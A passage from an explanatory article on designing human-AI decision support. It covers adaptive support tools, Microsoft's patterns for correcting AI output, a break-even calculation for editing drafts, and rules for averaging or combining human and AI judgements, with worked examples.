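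The experiments optimised only for accuracy and learning, and in the larger one, people's enjoyment of the task did not differ significantly between the kinds of support. But in Harvard's announcement, co-author Krzysztof Gajos says that engineers "can optimize for human happiness".

Adaptive support suits organisations whose staff, such as demand planners, make many similar decisions and later find out which were right. It would be much harder to build for bail judges, because nobody learns what the people they detained would have done if released. The organisation must first collect results under several kinds of help, some of which will work badly, and it may have to ask staff about their personalities. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called Modiste that learns which support suits each person while they use it. This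 avoids a separate round of data collection, but the tool has to try different kinds of help on real decisions.

### Making corrections easy

All these designs influence whether people edit. Software can also make an edit easier or harder once someone has decided to make it. Microsoft's *Pattern 9B*, part of the company's advice to software designers, recommends letting users edit every part of an AI system's output. Capped adjustment does the opposite by limiting how far people can move a forecast.

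Microsoft suggests two ways to let users correct an AI's output. The simpler is to treat the output as if the user had created it, so that they can edit a drafted email with the same keys and menus as one of their own. The other is to build special tools for correcting the AI. In either case, users may not realise that they can correct the output, or may not know how. In some settings, such as driving a car, stopping to correct the system could be dangerous.

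In a companion pattern, Microsoft recommends that software tell users it will learn from their corrections. This learning could save users from making the same correction again. The Indian ophthalmologists, for example, would not have to keep changing dollars to rupees. But software can also learn from bad edits. If sales software had treated the British planners' upward adjustments as corrections, it would have learned to forecast too high. Where the true outcome later becomes known, as it does with sales, the software should learn from that instead.

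Both patterns warn that correcting an AI system again and again can cost users more than doing the task themselves. If the system often needs correcting, Microsoft advises designers to consider turning the feature off or letting users do so. The advice comes without an experiment or a figure for how often is too often, but a simple calculation can supply one. Let *w* be the time it takes to do the task from scratch, *r* the time to check an AI draft, *c* the extra time to correct a draft that needs it, and *p* the share of drafts that need correcting. The AI saves time only if

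*r* + *p* × *c* < *w*

The ophthalmologists took 52 seconds to write an answer from scratch. When they revised drafts by instructing the model, their average times imply that an unchanged draft took about 25 seconds and a changed one 60 seconds more. At that rate, drafts stop saving time once doctors change more than about 45% of them. These doctors changed 35%, so they still saved a little time. With direct editing, a changed draft took only 29 seconds more than an unchanged one, so using drafts would have taken about as long as writing from scratch even if the doctors had changed every one. This calculation doesn't account for the quality of the answers.

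Interfaces that make correction easy best suit people who can recognise a good result, such as a shopkeeper checking the opening hours in a drafted advertisement. They are less suitable for people whose edits tend to do harm, because they speed up bad changes as well as good ones.

### Combining two judgements by a fixed rule

If people are bad at deciding how far to follow the AI, an organisation can take that decision away from them. The person gives a judgement without seeing the AI's, and a rule set in advance combines the two.

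The simplest way to combine a person's numerical estimate with an AI's is to average them. Suppose the true value is 90, the AI estimates 100 and the person estimates 84. The AI is 10 too high and the person 6 too low, so their average, 92, is only 2 too high. When both err in the same direction, the errors don't cancel out. If the person had estimated 104, the average would have been 102, which is worse than the AI's estimate but better than the person's.

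Averaging can help even if the person is less accurate than the AI. Let *a* be the typical size of the AI's errors and *h* that of the person's (technically, the square root of the average squared error). If neither tends to be too high or too low and their errors are unrelated, the typical error of the average is

√(*a*² + *h*²) / 2

Averaging the AI's estimate with the person's gives a smaller typical error than the AI alone whenever the person's typical error is less than about 1.73 times the AI's. If the AI's typical error is 10 and the person's is 15, the average has a typical error of about 9.0. If the person's is 20, the average's rises to about 11.2, so the AI alone would be better.

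The organisation can then give the AI's estimate more weight. The best weight is *h*² / (*a*² + *h*²), or 0.8 in the last example. The combined estimate then has a typical error of about 8.9, so even a person whose errors are twice as large as the AI's can improve the result.

The gain from averaging depends on the person and the AI making different mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a simple average beats the AI only when the person's typical error is less than about 1.3 times the AI's. The person should therefore give an estimate before seeing the AI's, because an estimate made afterwards is likely to move towards the AI's and share its errors. Fildes and colleagues halved the adjustments of planners who had started from the software's forecast, so their test did not average two independent judgements.

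Yes-or-no decisions can't be averaged. Instead, a person and an AI can answer independently, with a second person deciding only if they disagree. *Beyond AI advice* reanalyses ten datasets, including some on medical diagnosis and misinformation, to compare this method with the usual one, in which a person sees the AI's advice before deciding. Using a second person was more accurate, which the paper attributes to people's difficulty in telling good AI advice from bad.

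Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, two people are each right 70% of the time, and all three make errors independently. In 100 cases, the results would be as follows.

| First person and AI | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the right answer | 56 | 56 |
| Agree on the wrong answer | 6 | 0 |
| Disagree, so the second person decides | 38 | 26.6 |
| Total | 100 | 82.6 |

The rule is right 82.6% of the time, slightly more often than the AI alone, but it requires a second opinion in 38 of every 100 cases. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people were no better than before, the rule would be right 86.8% of the time, less often than the AI alone. Two people can outvote the AI, so the rule improves on it only when two people who agree are more likely to be right than the AI is. That will become less common as AI systems improve, although the rule may still be better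 than letting one person override the AI.

Fixed rules suit organisations that make many similar decisions and can measure how accurate their staff and their AI are. A hospital that has two specialists read each scan could replace one reading with an AI's and call in the second specialist only when the AI and the first specialist disagree. Such rules are of little use to an individual asking a chatbot for advice, or to a doctor answering a patient, because written answers can't be averaged.

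The main drawback of a fixed rule is that it gives private information, such as a planner's news of a lost customer, no more weight than any other guess. The organisation can reduce this problem by adding the news to the AI's data, or by letting planners depart from the rule if they record a specific fact that the AI lacks. Each person also has to make a full judgement every time, which takes time that an AI draft might have saved. People may also resist the rule, since many of the exam forecasters refused to use a model when they could not change its answers.
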